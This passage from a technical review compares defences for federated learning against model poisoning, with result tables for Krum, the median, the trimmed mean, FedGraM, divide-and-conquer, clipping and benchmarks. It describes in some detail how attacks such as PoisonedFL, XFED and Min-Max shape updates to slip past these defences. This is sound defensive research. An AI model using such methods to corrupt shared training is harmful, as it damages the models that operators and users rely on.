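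Mixing did much better in experiments than this bound suggests. The researchers trained on very uneven MNIST data (Dirichlet α = 0.1) with 17 devices, four of them compromised, and ran five attacks against each rule. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, under whichever attack did the most damage. Plain averaging without an attacker reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
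|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

The worst case is a fairer measure than an average over attacks because an attacker can choose the attack. With bucketing, the median and the trimmed mean get the same score because the 17 devices form nine groups, and dropping four values at each end leaves only the median.

The researchers used optimised versions of inner product manipulation and *A Little Is Enough*, but all five attacks are older than mixing. Even so, the best combination lost 19 points.

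### Momentum on the devices

Momentum reduces sampling noise but not the differences between devices' data. With λ = 0.9, the standard deviation of the noise falls to about 23% of its original value. If sampling noise and data differences contribute equally to the spread of honest updates, momentum reduces that spread by only 27%.

The experiments support this. In *Fixing by Mixing*, every device used momentum, yet Krum alone still fell to 10.2% accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues found that on non-IID MNIST, momentum alone was not enough against inner product manipulation or *A Little Is Enough*, but combining it with bucketing reduced the spread among honest devices' updates enough to help.

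Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, designed a backdoor attack against a rule that combines momentum with averaging the most tightly clustered m − c updates. The attack's success rate is weak evidence of its effect on overall accuracy. With 20% of devices compromised, raising the momentum parameter λ from 0 to 0.99 cut the success rate on IID CIFAR-10 from 91% to 71%. On non-IID FEMNIST, the rate fell only from 95% to 92%. The datasets differ in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if momentum removes only sampling noise.

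### Rejecting models that raise the error or loss

Fang and colleagues proposed two checks, along with their attacks, for a server that has its own small validation set. For each local model, the server runs the aggregation rule with and without that model and compares the two results on the validation set. One check removes the c local models that raise the error rate most, and the other removes the c that raise the loss most. The server then aggregates the rest. A combined version removes any model that either check would remove.

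They tested the checks on MNIST with logistic regression, 100 validation images and an attacker with partial knowledge. The table gives error rates.

| Defence | Krum, models crafted for Krum | Trimmed mean, models crafted for trimmed mean | Median, models crafted for trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no check | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Attack, no check | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Attack, error check | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
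| Attack, loss check | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Attack, both checks | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The loss check completely undid the attack on the trimmed mean, while the error check hardly helped. One local model in a hundred changes the trimmed mean very little. The loss reflects such small changes, but the error rate on 100 images can only change in steps of one percentage point.

Krum remained badly damaged under every check, probably because the crafted models are near-copies of one another. If the server removes the copy that Krum selected, Krum can select another with much the same result. The checks can also do harm by removing honest models. When the attacker sent models crafted for Krum to a server using the trimmed mean, the loss check raised the error rate from 0.15 to 0.18.

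Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed a simple attack against these checks, in which the compromised devices send the honest mean plus an arbitrarily large vector. The underlying rule discards these huge updates, so it returns nearly the same average of honest updates with or without the update being scored, whether that update is malicious or honest. All updates therefore get almost equal scores, and the server cannot tell which ones to remove.

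Some of the huge updates survive and ruin the model. With a check built on the trimmed mean, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, from 96.1% to 11.9% on MNIST and from 86.0% to 2.9% on FEMNIST. The trimmed mean without any check lost less accuracy under the attack tailored to it, falling by 45.8, 11.0 and 24.3 points respectively on the same datasets.

The attack works this well only if the server averages the updates that pass the check. Fang and colleagues instead apply the aggregation rule again at that stage, and a trimmed mean would discard the huge values. The attack still shows that the scores are uninformative in this case, so their version would be no safer than the aggregation rule alone.

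### FLTrust and FedGraM

In FLTrust, the server instead computes its own update from a small clean dataset and judges the devices' updates by how closely their directions match it. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that crafted updates can imitate the honest direction, and that updates from honest devices with different data also differ in direction. Özfatura and colleagues object that privacy may rule out keeping such a dataset on the server.

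The more recent *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) needs much less data, with just one example of each class held on the server. The server feeds these examples to every local model and records their embeddings, the internal representations that the model's last layers use to classify them. A useful model should represent different classes differently, so for each model the server computes the cosine similarity between every pair of embeddings and combines the results into one number, the norm of the similarity matrix. With ten classes, this norm is about 3.2 if the embeddings are all perpendicular and 10 if they are identical. The server discards the 30% of local models with the highest norms and averages the others.

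The researchers simulated 500 devices, with the server selecting a tenth of them each round, and varied the Dirichlet parameter α from 10 down to 0.2. At α = 1 on CIFAR-10, with 15% of devices compromised, FedGraM kept 73.1% accuracy under the Min-Max attack, compared with 50.8% for the trimmed mean. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, the figures were 72.6% and 48.8%. FedGraM also withstood all the existing attacks in the study at α = 0.2.

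Wu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defence. The compromised devices ignore the labels and train their models to spread the embeddings of all examples as far apart as possible. Such a model separates the server's examples well but classifies badly. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent when the server averages the remaining models and when it applies the trimmed mean to them. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

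| Dataset | α | FedGraM, then average | FedGraM, then trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 22.0 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 40.5 | 65.8 |
| SVHN | 10 | 35.0 | 93.2 |
| SVHN | 0.2 | 43.6 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 5.4 | 42.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 11.7 | 37.8 |

The attack succeeds when FedGraM is used alone, but adding the trimmed mean largely repairs the damage because the crafted models lie far from the honest ones. An attacker who knew about both stages could spread the embeddings while keeping the parameters close to the honest ones, but the paper doesn't test this.

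FedGraM also depends on the server having examples of every class. When the server had examples of only some classes at α = 0.2, FedGraM failed against Min-Sum on all three datasets. Wu and colleagues sampled the server's examples from the devices' own data, which a real server might not be able to do.

### Divide-and-conquer

Crafted updates share a direction, even when each is close to the honest updates. Divide-and-conquer, the replacement rule by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, searches for that direction. The server picks a random subset of the parameters, 10,000 in their experiments, and subtracts the mean from the updates. It then finds the direction in which the updates vary most, scores each update by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, and removes the updates with the highest scores. The server can repeat this with other random subsets. It averages the updates that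 it kept every time.

The guarantee assumes that honest updates come from one distribution whose variance is at most σ² in every direction. Crafted and honest updates are then separable if the distance between their means is at least

σ · √(6m/c).

With 20 of 100 devices compromised, the required distance is about 5.5σ, measured over all 10,000 sampled parameters together. If the noise in these parameters is independent, a shift of just 0.055 SD in each one adds up to 5.5σ. The smallest shift that *A Little Is Enough* would use here is 0.29 SD, over five times as large. Small shifts that look harmless in each parameter can therefore stand out clearly when the server considers many parameters together.

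Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also designed an attack against their own rule, divide-and-conquer. The attacker knows the honest updates and the algorithm, but not which parameters the server will sample. The attacker then looks for the largest perturbation at which the server still keeps all the crafted updates. On IID CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, this attack damaged divide-and-conquer the most, lowering accuracy by 6.1 points. The best earlier rule in the comparison lost 36.8 points under its worst attack. With VGG11, divide-and-conquer lost at most 6.3 points, compared with 32.5 for the best earlier rule.

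Non-IID data can make the server score updates along a direction that the attack doesn't use. In the earlier example with two parameters, 80 honest devices all raise the second by 1, but half raise the first and half lower it. Suppose 20 crafted updates don't change the first parameter and lower the second by 1.2. The updates still vary most along the first parameter, where the crafted ones lie at the mean and score zero, so the server removes 20 honest updates and keeps every crafted one. The average change in the second parameter falls to 0.45, lower than the 0.56 that plain averaging would give. If the honest devices disagree twice as much about the first parameter, each crafted update can lower the second by more than 3.4, which makes the average change negative.

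The FEMNIST results are consistent with this. The table shows the attack impact on divide-and-conquer in percentage points. Accuracy without an attack was 86.6%.

| Attacker | Tailored to earlier rules | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Designed against divide-and-conquer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the honest updates | 48.1 | 13.8 | 79.3 | 78.6 |
| Does not know them | 12.7 | 9.3 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

An attacker with full knowledge could reduce accuracy under divide-and-conquer to 7.3%, while the trimmed mean kept 57.0% under the worst attack on it. When the attacker did not know the honest updates, divide-and-conquer kept at least 73.9%, and the trimmed mean 61.5%. How safe divide-and-conquer is on non-IID data thus depends heavily on what the attacker can see. Adding resampling removed its advantage against attackers who did not know the honest updates, raising their impact to between 43 and 79 points.

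### EnCAgg

EnCAgg also looks for the directions in which updates vary most, but it uses updates from a few devices, at least two, that are known to be honest as a reference. It projects all updates onto the two main directions and uses the distances between the known honest updates to decide how close two updates must be to belong together. It then keeps the cluster that these honest updates identify. Other honest updates may be unusual enough to fall outside the cluster, so a small generator network produces artificial points along its edge. A second round of clustering then connects nearby outliers to the cluster through these points.

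Zhang and colleagues designed EnCAgg for attackers who decide in each round whether to send crafted updates, so the server needs no estimate of c. However, their threat model assumes that attackers do not know the aggregation rule, which excludes attacks designed against it. An attacker who knew the rule could try deviating in a direction where honest devices agree, as in the two-parameter example. The projection would hide this deviation if the honest devices' disagreements filled both main directions.

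### Norm bounding and centred clipping

A server can also accept every update but limit its length. In norm bounding, the server shortens any update longer than a threshold τ to length τ and then averages. Centred clipping measures length from a reference point v instead, usually the previous round's result:

v + (1/m) · Σ (x_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖x_i − v‖),

where x_i is what device i sends. Each device can move the result by at most τ/m from v, and the server does not discard anybody. Karimireddy and colleagues combine it with momentum on the devices.

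On the imbalanced version of MNIST without an attacker, centred clipping reached 98.78%, as good as plain averaging. Under the mimic attack it reached 91.53%, or 92.56% with bucketing, far above Krum and the median. Plain averaging also does well in both tests, so the results mainly show that clipping avoids the harm that selective rules do to unusual honest devices. Karimireddy and colleagues nevertheless recommend centred clipping for practical use. The proof for centred clipping covers up to 10% compromised devices and requires a clipping radius τ that fits the spread of honest devices' updates, which the server does not know.

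An attacker can shift the reference point over several rounds, because each round's result becomes the next v. In the spread set of the nine-device example, v starts at 1.0, τ is 0.5 and three compromised devices send very low values. The server's result is 0.83 in the first round and 0.70 in the second. If the honest updates stayed the same, the result would drift to 0, which is also what the median returns under extreme crafted values.

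Özfatura and colleagues designed an attack on centred clipping, called relocated orthogonal perturbation, that exploits the reference point. The server has to broadcast the new model, so the attacker can work out the previous aggregate and place the crafted updates around it, where clipping does not shorten them. The attack reduced the accuracy of centred clipping and other robust rules by up to 33% in image classification. The attacker knows the honest devices' data but not the aggregation rule. Özfatura and colleagues conclude that good results against older attacks had given "a false sense of security".

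Yang and colleagues attacked a version of clipping that limits the length of each update itself and so is closer to norm bounding. Their attacker starts from an honest update and moves each parameter against its sign, as far as possible without exceeding the length limit τ. The table gives accuracy in percent with τ = 10, for an attacker who knows the honest updates. On FEMNIST, the server also used bucketing.

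| Compromised devices | CIFAR-10, IID | FEMNIST, non-IID, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 92 |
| 2% | 64 | 83 |
| 5% | 45 | 10 |
| 10% | 11 | 9 |
| 20% | 11 | 9 |

A few devices can do this much damage if τ is large compared with the honest updates. If 5% of devices are compromised and send updates of length τ in the opposite direction to the honest mean, they cancel the honest devices' progress when τ is 19 times the length of that mean. Honest updates tend to shrink during training, so a fixed τ that is safe at the start may be too large later.

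Lowering the clipping threshold τ to 1 helped against this attack, and accuracy on FEMNIST was 85% with 20% of devices compromised. But when the attacker aimed for a length of 10 or more, accuracy dropped to about 10%, even though the server shortened those updates to length 1. A short crafted update still consists partly of the honest update it started from, while a very long one points almost entirely in the harmful direction and keeps that direction after clipping. The attack therefore doesn't need to avoid clipping, although Yang and colleagues designed it to do so.

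With τ = 0.1, the most damaging of these attacks left FEMNIST accuracy at 60%, but the CIFAR-10 model reached only 12% even without an attacker, because honest devices could no longer move it far enough. Bucketing did not protect clipping either. FEMNIST accuracy under attack stayed between 3% and 15% without bucketing and with each of the three bucketing settings in the study.

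## Benchmarks that rerun the attacks side by side

Most of the results so far come from papers that each built their own simulation. When two papers disagree about an attack, the cause may be the network, the batch size or the attack code rather than the aggregation rule. A benchmark removes some of these differences by running many attacks and rules with the same code.

### The 2025 benchmark

*SoK* tested 15 attacks, eight of them model poisoning, against 17 defences. The researchers trained a small network on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10, with IID data and with uneven data (Dirichlet α = 0.5). The attacker appears to have controlled 24 of 50 devices on MNIST and 4 of 20 on CIFAR-10.

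The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the eight model poisoning attacks, when devices train for one local epoch per round.

| Rule | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2 | 47.0 | 57.4 | 51.1 |
| Krum | 70.4 | 45.5 | 65.8 | 43.9 |
| Bulyan | 69.8 | 44.6 | 64.5 | 43.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6 | 39.8 | 62.6 | 56.1 |
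| Median | 91.9 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 61.0 |

The median did best in every column, while Krum and Bulyan did worse than plain averaging on uneven data. These scores are averages over eight attacks, so a method with a good score can still fail badly under one of them.

The MNIST results are also of little use for judging the rules' guarantees, which with 50 devices cover at most 23 compromised ones for Krum and 11 for Bulyan. On CIFAR-10, four of the 20 devices are compromised, which is within both rules' limits for that number of devices.

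The trimmed mean's result on MNIST seems to come from its settings. If the server drops the 24 highest and 24 lowest of 50 values, it averages the middle two, as the median does. Yet the two rules are 19 points apart on IID data, so the server almost certainly trimmed fewer values than there were compromised devices. *SoK* followed the original papers' settings as closely as possible, and those may have been chosen for a smaller share of compromised devices.

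A similar problem affects the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, which did well on MNIST and poorly on CIFAR-10. *SoK* attributes this to small values of z and concludes that the attack adapts badly to new datasets. However, z depends only on the total number of devices and how many are compromised. It was 1.43 on MNIST, with 24 of 50 devices compromised, and 0.16 on CIFAR-10, with 4 of 20, so the attack was about nine times weaker on CIFAR-10 before training began.

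The benchmark is more informative about uneven data because it reports accuracy without an attack for each setting. The next table shows attack impact, which is that baseline minus the accuracy under attack, in percentage points. The figures are averaged over all the defences, with one local epoch per round.

| Attack | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
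| Attack by Fang and colleagues | 29.3 | 47.8 | 21.4 | 33.9 |
| Min-Max | 9.7 | 66.1 | 7.6 | 13.1 |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 8.2 | 62.1 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| Random noise | 38.9 | 27.5 | 22.6 | 20.2 |

Uneven data strengthened all three attacks that hide a directed deviation among honest updates, as the theory predicts. It did not strengthen random noise, which has no common direction.

Random noise ranks among the three most effective attacks overall in the *SoK* benchmark, along with sign reversal and the attack by Fang and colleagues. This ranking averages results across defences, including some that let very large updates through. It doesn't apply to Krum or the median, which *SoK* describes as effective against noise. The benchmark describes only the version of Fang and colleagues' attack made for Krum, so it probably never tested the trimmed mean and the median against the version made for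 them.

Bucketing, which the researchers combined with Krum, had the lowest average accuracy of any defence on both datasets. The share of compromised devices explains much of this. Even with groups of two, about 73% of the groups on MNIST and 37% on CIFAR-10 would contain a compromised device, and Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantee for Krum requires that less than a quarter of the groups do.

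With five local epochs per round, Bulyan's accuracy under attack on uneven CIFAR-10 data rose from 43.3% to 71.4%, and Krum's rose from 43.9% to 57.5%. Accuracy without an attack rose by only about ten points. More local training helped Bulyan even on uneven data, although these runs also included more training in total.

### Six attacks, three datasets and no reliable rule

In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) report results for each attack separately. They simulated 25 devices with IID data, nine of them compromised. Besides familiar attacks, they ran Sine, which exploits defences that compare updates by similarity, and PoisonedFL, which keeps pushing the model in one direction. They did not test the attack by Fang and colleagues.

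The table gives final accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and Purchase, in that order. Guessing would give 10%, 10% and 1%.

| Attack | Krum | Bulyan | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough* | 24 / 89 / 30 | 24 / 85 / 19 | 40 / 77 / 66 | 35 / 84 / 66 |
| Inner product manipulation | 48 / 83 / 61 | 44 / 81 / 67 | 10 / 10 / 1 | 14 / 80 / 61 |
| Min-Max | 18 / 10 / 2 | 10 / 10 / 1 | 22 / 47 / 4 | 11 / 76 / 23 |
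| Min-Sum | 10 / 10 / 3 | 13 / 10 / 3 | 10 / 80 / 1 | 10 / 79 / 2 |
| Sine | 49 / 80 / 58 | 57 / 81 / 83 | 10 / 52 / 1 | 34 / 81 / 82 |
| PoisonedFL | 57 / 84 / 72 | 32 / 82 / 70 | 10 / 10 / 1 | 14 / 47 / 8 |

Every rule's accuracy falls to about chance in at least one setting. Krum reaches 89% on Fashion-MNIST under one attack and 10% under another. The dataset matters as much as the attack. Under *A Little Is Enough*, Krum beats plain averaging by 34 points on Fashion-MNIST but trails it by 29 points on CIFAR-10. The median, the best of the four rules in the 2025 benchmark, gets no more than 35% on CIFAR-10 in this one, probably partly because the attacker controls 36% of the devices rather than the 20% in the 2025 benchmark.

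Some of the good results depend on the attack settings. The inner product manipulation attack used ε = 10, which makes the crafted updates very long. Krum had already withstood the attack at that value in *Fall of Empires*, so its results here of 48%, 83% and 61% do not show how it would perform against the shorter updates that defeat it.

The trimmed mean's collapse under the same attack is suspicious for the opposite reason. If the server drops nine values at each end and honest values follow a bell curve, extreme values shift the trimmed mean by about 0.90 standard deviations and the median by about 0.78. That difference seems too small to explain why accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 10% with the trimmed mean and 80% with the median. The server may have trimmed too little here as well. The test also exceeded Bulyan's limit of five compromised devices out of 25.

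Shome and Eiers ran these tests to evaluate their own defence, CRAFT. The server compresses and decompresses each update, measures how the update changes, and gives less weight to updates that change differently from most. CRAFT was the most accurate method in 7 of the 18 settings and within 1.7 points of the best in the others. Divide-and-conquer was nearly as accurate and never fell below 51% on CIFAR-10, but unlike CRAFT, it needs an estimate of c.

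Divide-and-conquer and CRAFT both suit IID data. In *SoK*, with one local epoch, divide-and-conquer beat the median on IID CIFAR-10 by 75.2% to 71.4% but lost on uneven data by 52.3% to 61.0%. Shome and Eiers place strongly non-IID data outside CRAFT's main scope. In their Min-Max test on CIFAR-10, making the data more uneven by lowering α from 1 to 0.3 raised the crafted updates' share of the total weight from 0.28% to 1.21%, still far below 36%. They also tested an attacker that adapts to CRAFT, but it could change only the length of the inner product attack's updates, so a better-designed attack could do more harm.

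### PoisonedFL

Fang and colleagues recompute the direction of their attack in every round and expect the deviations to add up. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that these deviations often cancel out. Fang and Gong had also worked on the earlier attack, so a poor implementation of it is unlikely to explain this result.

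They ran the earlier attack on MNIST with the trimmed mean and measured the share of parameters that the attacker pushed in the opposite direction from the previous round. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, the share was about 10% and the error rate was high. In the last 1,500 or so rounds, the share was over 40%, close to the 50% that random directions would give, and the model recovered. The damage that Fang and colleagues measured after 2,000 rounds may therefore partly disappear with longer training.

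In PoisonedFL, the attacker draws a random sign for each parameter once, at the start, and keeps it for the whole of training. The attack doesn't need to know which way honest training is going, because moving a model far enough in almost any random direction ruins it. In each round, all compromised devices send

λ · v_j · s_j

for parameter j, where s_j is the fixed sign, v_j sets the relative size of the change and λ sets the overall length. The attacker estimates v_j from the last change in the global model, after subtracting a rescaled copy of the previous crafted update. This makes the crafted update resemble honest ones in which parameters change most.

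The attacker sets λ to a multiple of the length of the global model's last change, starting at eight. To check whether the server is rejecting the crafted updates, the attacker compares the global model's movement over the past 50 rounds with the fixed signs. If the signs match no more often than chance would explain, the attacker cuts the multiple by 30%, but never below 0.5. In a model with a million parameters, matches in only about 50.12% of them are enough to reject chance at the 1% level.

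All of this requires only the global models that the server sends out. In the paper's supplement (2025), a huge fixed λ did about as much damage as an adjusted one against the median and the trimmed mean, because extreme values shift the results of these rules even when they are discarded. Multi-Krum discards whole updates, so the attacker has to adjust λ. With an adjusted λ, about 32% of the crafted updates got past Multi-Krum on Purchase.

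The main PoisonedFL experiments used 1,200 honest devices and 240 compromised ones, a sixth of the total. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the accuracy of models trained with Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or the median to the level of random guessing. The paper did not test single Krum or Bulyan. In the comparison by Shome and Eiers, both held up much better than the trimmed mean and the median, and on CIFAR-10 Krum did better under PoisonedFL than under any other attack.

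### XFED

PoisonedFL needs no honest updates, but its devices must share the same signs. In XFED, the attack by Mouri and colleagues, compromised devices don't communicate at all during training. Each one computes its own honest update u and sends

u − μ · u/‖u‖.

Each attacking device sends its honest update u multiplied by 1 − μ/‖u‖. If μ is twice the length of u, the device sends the exact opposite of u. The devices don't need to agree on a direction, because honest updates usually have a component in common, and so do their opposites.

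Each device computes μ from the last eight changes in the global model. For each parameter, it takes the median change plus four times the typical deviation from that median, and μ is the length of the resulting vector. A second version of XFED reverses signs instead, but it was usually weaker.

Both papers compare their own attack with the one by Fang and colleagues and with Min-Max. The table gives attack impact in percentage points. Where there are two figures, the first is from Xie, Fang and Gong, and the second is from Mouri and colleagues.

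| Data and rule | Attack by Fang and colleagues | Min-Max | PoisonedFL | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Multi-Krum | 3.9 / 11.9 | 4.1 / 9.1 | 73.2 / 4.7 | 12.5 |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 3.5 / 21.3 | 3.5 / 13.6 | 86.6 / 14.0 | 15.2 |
| MNIST, median | 3.7 / 14.3 | 3.8 / 11.4 | 81.8 / 8.3 | 12.2 |
| Purchase, Multi-Krum | 5.7 / 17.6 | 3.5 / 9.5 | 62.5 / 4.7 | 17.5 |
| Purchase, trimmed mean | 61.7 / 21.1 | 12.4 / 36.1 | 45.5 / 43.0 | 43.4 |
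| Purchase, median | 33.5 / 7.1 | 22.1 / 35.5 | 53.8 / 35.7 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum | 9.6 / 12.6 | 10.0 / 20.6 | 55.3 / 3.5 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 15.4 / 52.4 | 14.4 / 16.0 | 55.3 / 50.9 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-10, median | 17.5 / 34.6 | 20.1 / 20.5 | 55.5 / 38.2 | 26.1 |

XFED did more damage than Min-Max in all nine rows, sometimes by only a point. Fang and colleagues' attack did more damage than XFED in five of them, but it requires coordination between devices and knowledge of the aggregation rule. XFED is therefore about as strong as older attacks on these rules while needing far less of both. It did the most damage to defences that look for outliers among whole updates. On MNIST, several of these lost about 80 points, while the trimmed mean, the median and Multi-Krum lost 15 or less.

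PoisonedFL's results are much harder to reconcile. With the trimmed mean on MNIST, it lowered accuracy by 86.6 points in tests by its designers, Xie, Fang and Gong, and by 14.0 points in later tests by Mouri and colleagues. Training length is one likely reason, because a small constant push needs time to build up. The designers trained for 6,000 rounds on MNIST, and Mouri and colleagues for 275. Mouri and colleagues also describe PoisonedFL as very sensitive to its parameters and better suited to systems where the server selects a few devices from a large population.

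In a simulation on Purchase, the server selected 100 of 10,000 devices per round. PoisonedFL's impact on Multi-Krum rose from 4.7 to 41.4 points, but Min-Max's also rose, from 9.5 to 42.5. When 20% of all devices are compromised, a random selection of 100 includes more than 20 compromised ones in about 44% of rounds. A server that assumes 20 would therefore often underestimate c, the number of compromised devices in the round.

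Uneven data did not help XFED. As Mouri and colleagues raised p, the attack's impact stayed roughly the same on MNIST and fell on Purchase, where accuracy without an attack also fell. This fits the earlier finding that uneven data can mislead an attacker with partial knowledge, because each device derives its direction from its own data alone.

### Limits of the comparisons

Both *SoK* and Mouri and colleagues have published their code, which makes it possible to find errors of the kind described above. But sharing code doesn't ensure that each method runs with suitable parameters. In *SoK*, the defence FoolsGold could not run on CIFAR-10 at all because its settings did not fit.

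Mouri and colleagues tested Fashion-MNIST with two different networks, and some of their figures for three older attacks may have been copied from one network's results to the other's. Against Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and the median, eight of the nine impacts match across the two networks to two decimal places. Separate runs are unlikely to agree so closely.

Researchers who propose a new method also choose the methods they compare it with, the datasets and the length of training. But Xie, Fang and Gong gave the older attacks an advantage by giving them access to every honest update, and they configured the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum with the number of compromised devices. PoisonedFL's lead in their tests is therefore real for long training runs, but the later results show that it doesn't extend to every system.

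A benchmark of fixed attacks can also make a rule look safer than it is. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning with A Pill*, took existing attacks, including Min-Max and two by Fang and colleagues, and applied each to only a small, important part of the network. They placed the result inside an estimated honest update and adjusted its size to avoid detection. Across nine aggregation rules, including Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the median, this more than doubled the average error rate and in some cases raised the error rate up to sevenfold. A rule that passed a test against the original attacks could still fail against the modified versions.

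## Studies under deployment conditions

Most of the simulations so far gave the attacker about a fifth of the devices. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has about a billion installations, and Google trains some of its language models by federated learning. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out that an attacker with 25% of these devices, as some attack papers assume, would control 250 million phones. They conclude that federated learning on phones is highly robust in practice, even with defences that need little computation. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they knew such systems well but also had a stake in the conclusion.

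### How many phones an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit on compromised devices at 0.01% for model poisoning. They put it at 0.1% for data poisoning, because the attacker doesn't have to break into the training software. They base these limits on surveys of production systems and discussions among experts.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also estimate what an attack would cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and take full control of their operating systems. Out of a billion phones, 25% (250 million) would cost $6.25 billion, while 0.01% (100,000) would cost $2.5 million. The attacker could also rent access to phones that malware has already hijacked. Either way, the attacker would have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep the attack working as the app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the same team could instead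 use its access to steal passwords or commit bank fraud. Someone inside the company that makes the app might reach a much larger share of phones, but would probably control the server too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

### Small shares and small samples

A server with millions of devices selects only a few of them in each round. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated this with devices that held different data and trained for two to five epochs per round.

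| Dataset | Devices | Devices per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 |

The researchers tested the existing attacks and a stronger one they designed. In the new attack, compromised devices train the global model to increase its loss, then rescale the update so it gets past the aggregation rule.

If 0.01% of devices are compromised, a random sample of 50 includes one of them in about one round in 200. At the realistic shares, no attack reduced accuracy by more than 1 percentage point under norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean on any of the three datasets. Even with 1% of devices compromised, the reduction stayed below 1 point in most settings. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of devices compromised, to check whether small deviations added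 up. Accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than 5% under norm bounding.

Two details weaken these results. A share of 0.01% is three devices out of 34,000 but less than one device out of 1,000 or 5,000, so the CIFAR-10 and Purchase figures for this share cannot come from a fixed set of compromised devices. Also, in the paper's description of the trimmed mean, the server drops as many values at each end as there are compromised devices in the round, a number that a real server would not know. In most rounds that number is zero, which makes the trimmed mean identical to averaging.

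Norm bounding, which shortens long updates before averaging, did about as well as rules that need more computation. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, or 12.5 million pairs when 5,000 devices take part in a round. With 10% of devices compromised, attacks on FEMNIST did more damage to the trimmed mean than to norm bounding. But norm bounding needs a well-chosen length limit, as the later attack by Yang and colleagues showed.

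### Is plain averaging safe?

Shejwalkar and colleagues make the same claim for plain averaging, but their figures for FEMNIST conflict. In the introduction, they report that model poisoning with 0.01% of devices lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4% on FEMNIST, from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on Purchase. In the results section, they report a loss of about 2 points on FEMNIST, from a baseline of 82.3%. For data poisoning with 0.1% of devices, they report a loss on FEMNIST of 2 points in the introduction and about 5 in the results section. They do not explain either difference.

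The conflict matters because a loss of 10 points would be serious by the paper's own standard. Shejwalkar and colleagues write that a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a real service. They add that the operator might never notice, because it has no benchmark for the accuracy the model should have reached.

Their measure of accuracy also favours averaging, because they score the best model from any round rather than the last one. In their attack on averaging, a compromised device multiplies its update by a huge number, such as 10^20, and they report that the global model learns nothing further once the server has selected such a device. With 50 devices per round and 0.01% compromised, the chance of selecting at least one compromised device in 500 rounds is 92%. A small measured loss of accuracy may therefore mean only that the model was already quite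 accurate before the server selected one. The server would benefit from that earlier accuracy only if it noticed the damage and went back to an earlier model.

Larger samples make this problem worse. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a production server may sample up to 5,000 devices per round. At that size, 39% of rounds would include a compromised device even if only 0.01% of all devices were compromised. One device in 5,000 would have little influence on the robust rules, but it is enough to ruin an average that doesn't limit the length of updates.

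### Krum's losses without an attack

Shejwalkar and colleagues did not attack Krum or Bulyan, because both lost too much accuracy even when every device was honest. They also left out the median and used the trimmed mean to represent rules that treat each parameter separately. The table gives accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 with 1,000 devices and no attacker.

| Rule | Accuracy (%) | Attacked in the study |
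|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 86.6 | Yes |
| Norm bounding | 86.6 | Yes |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 | Yes |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2 | Yes |
| Median | 84.2 | No |
| Bulyan | 81.1 | No |
| Krum | 46.9 | No |

Krum returns the model of a single device, and each device held only about 50 images. Krum lowered accuracy by almost 40 points, far more than the attacks lowered it under the other rules at realistic shares of compromised devices. An operator would therefore have little reason to use Krum, even if it withstood attacks well. The study supports Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean under deployment conditions, but gives no direct evidence about how well Krum, Bulyan or the median would withstand attacks under those conditions.

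### Sampling when many devices are compromised

Random sampling protects the robust rules much less when the attacker controls a large share of the devices, because the sample contains the same share of compromised devices on average. Fang and colleagues found that, with 20% of devices compromised, changing the number of devices per round made no noticeable difference to their attack on the median. Shejwalkar and colleagues found the same for robust rules with 1% of devices compromised.

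Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found a difference when they repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with 20% of the 50 devices compromised but only ten taking part in each round. The table gives the impact of their tailored attack in percentage points, first for an attacker who knows the honest updates and then for one who doesn't.

| Rule | All 50 devices per round | 10 of 50 devices per round |
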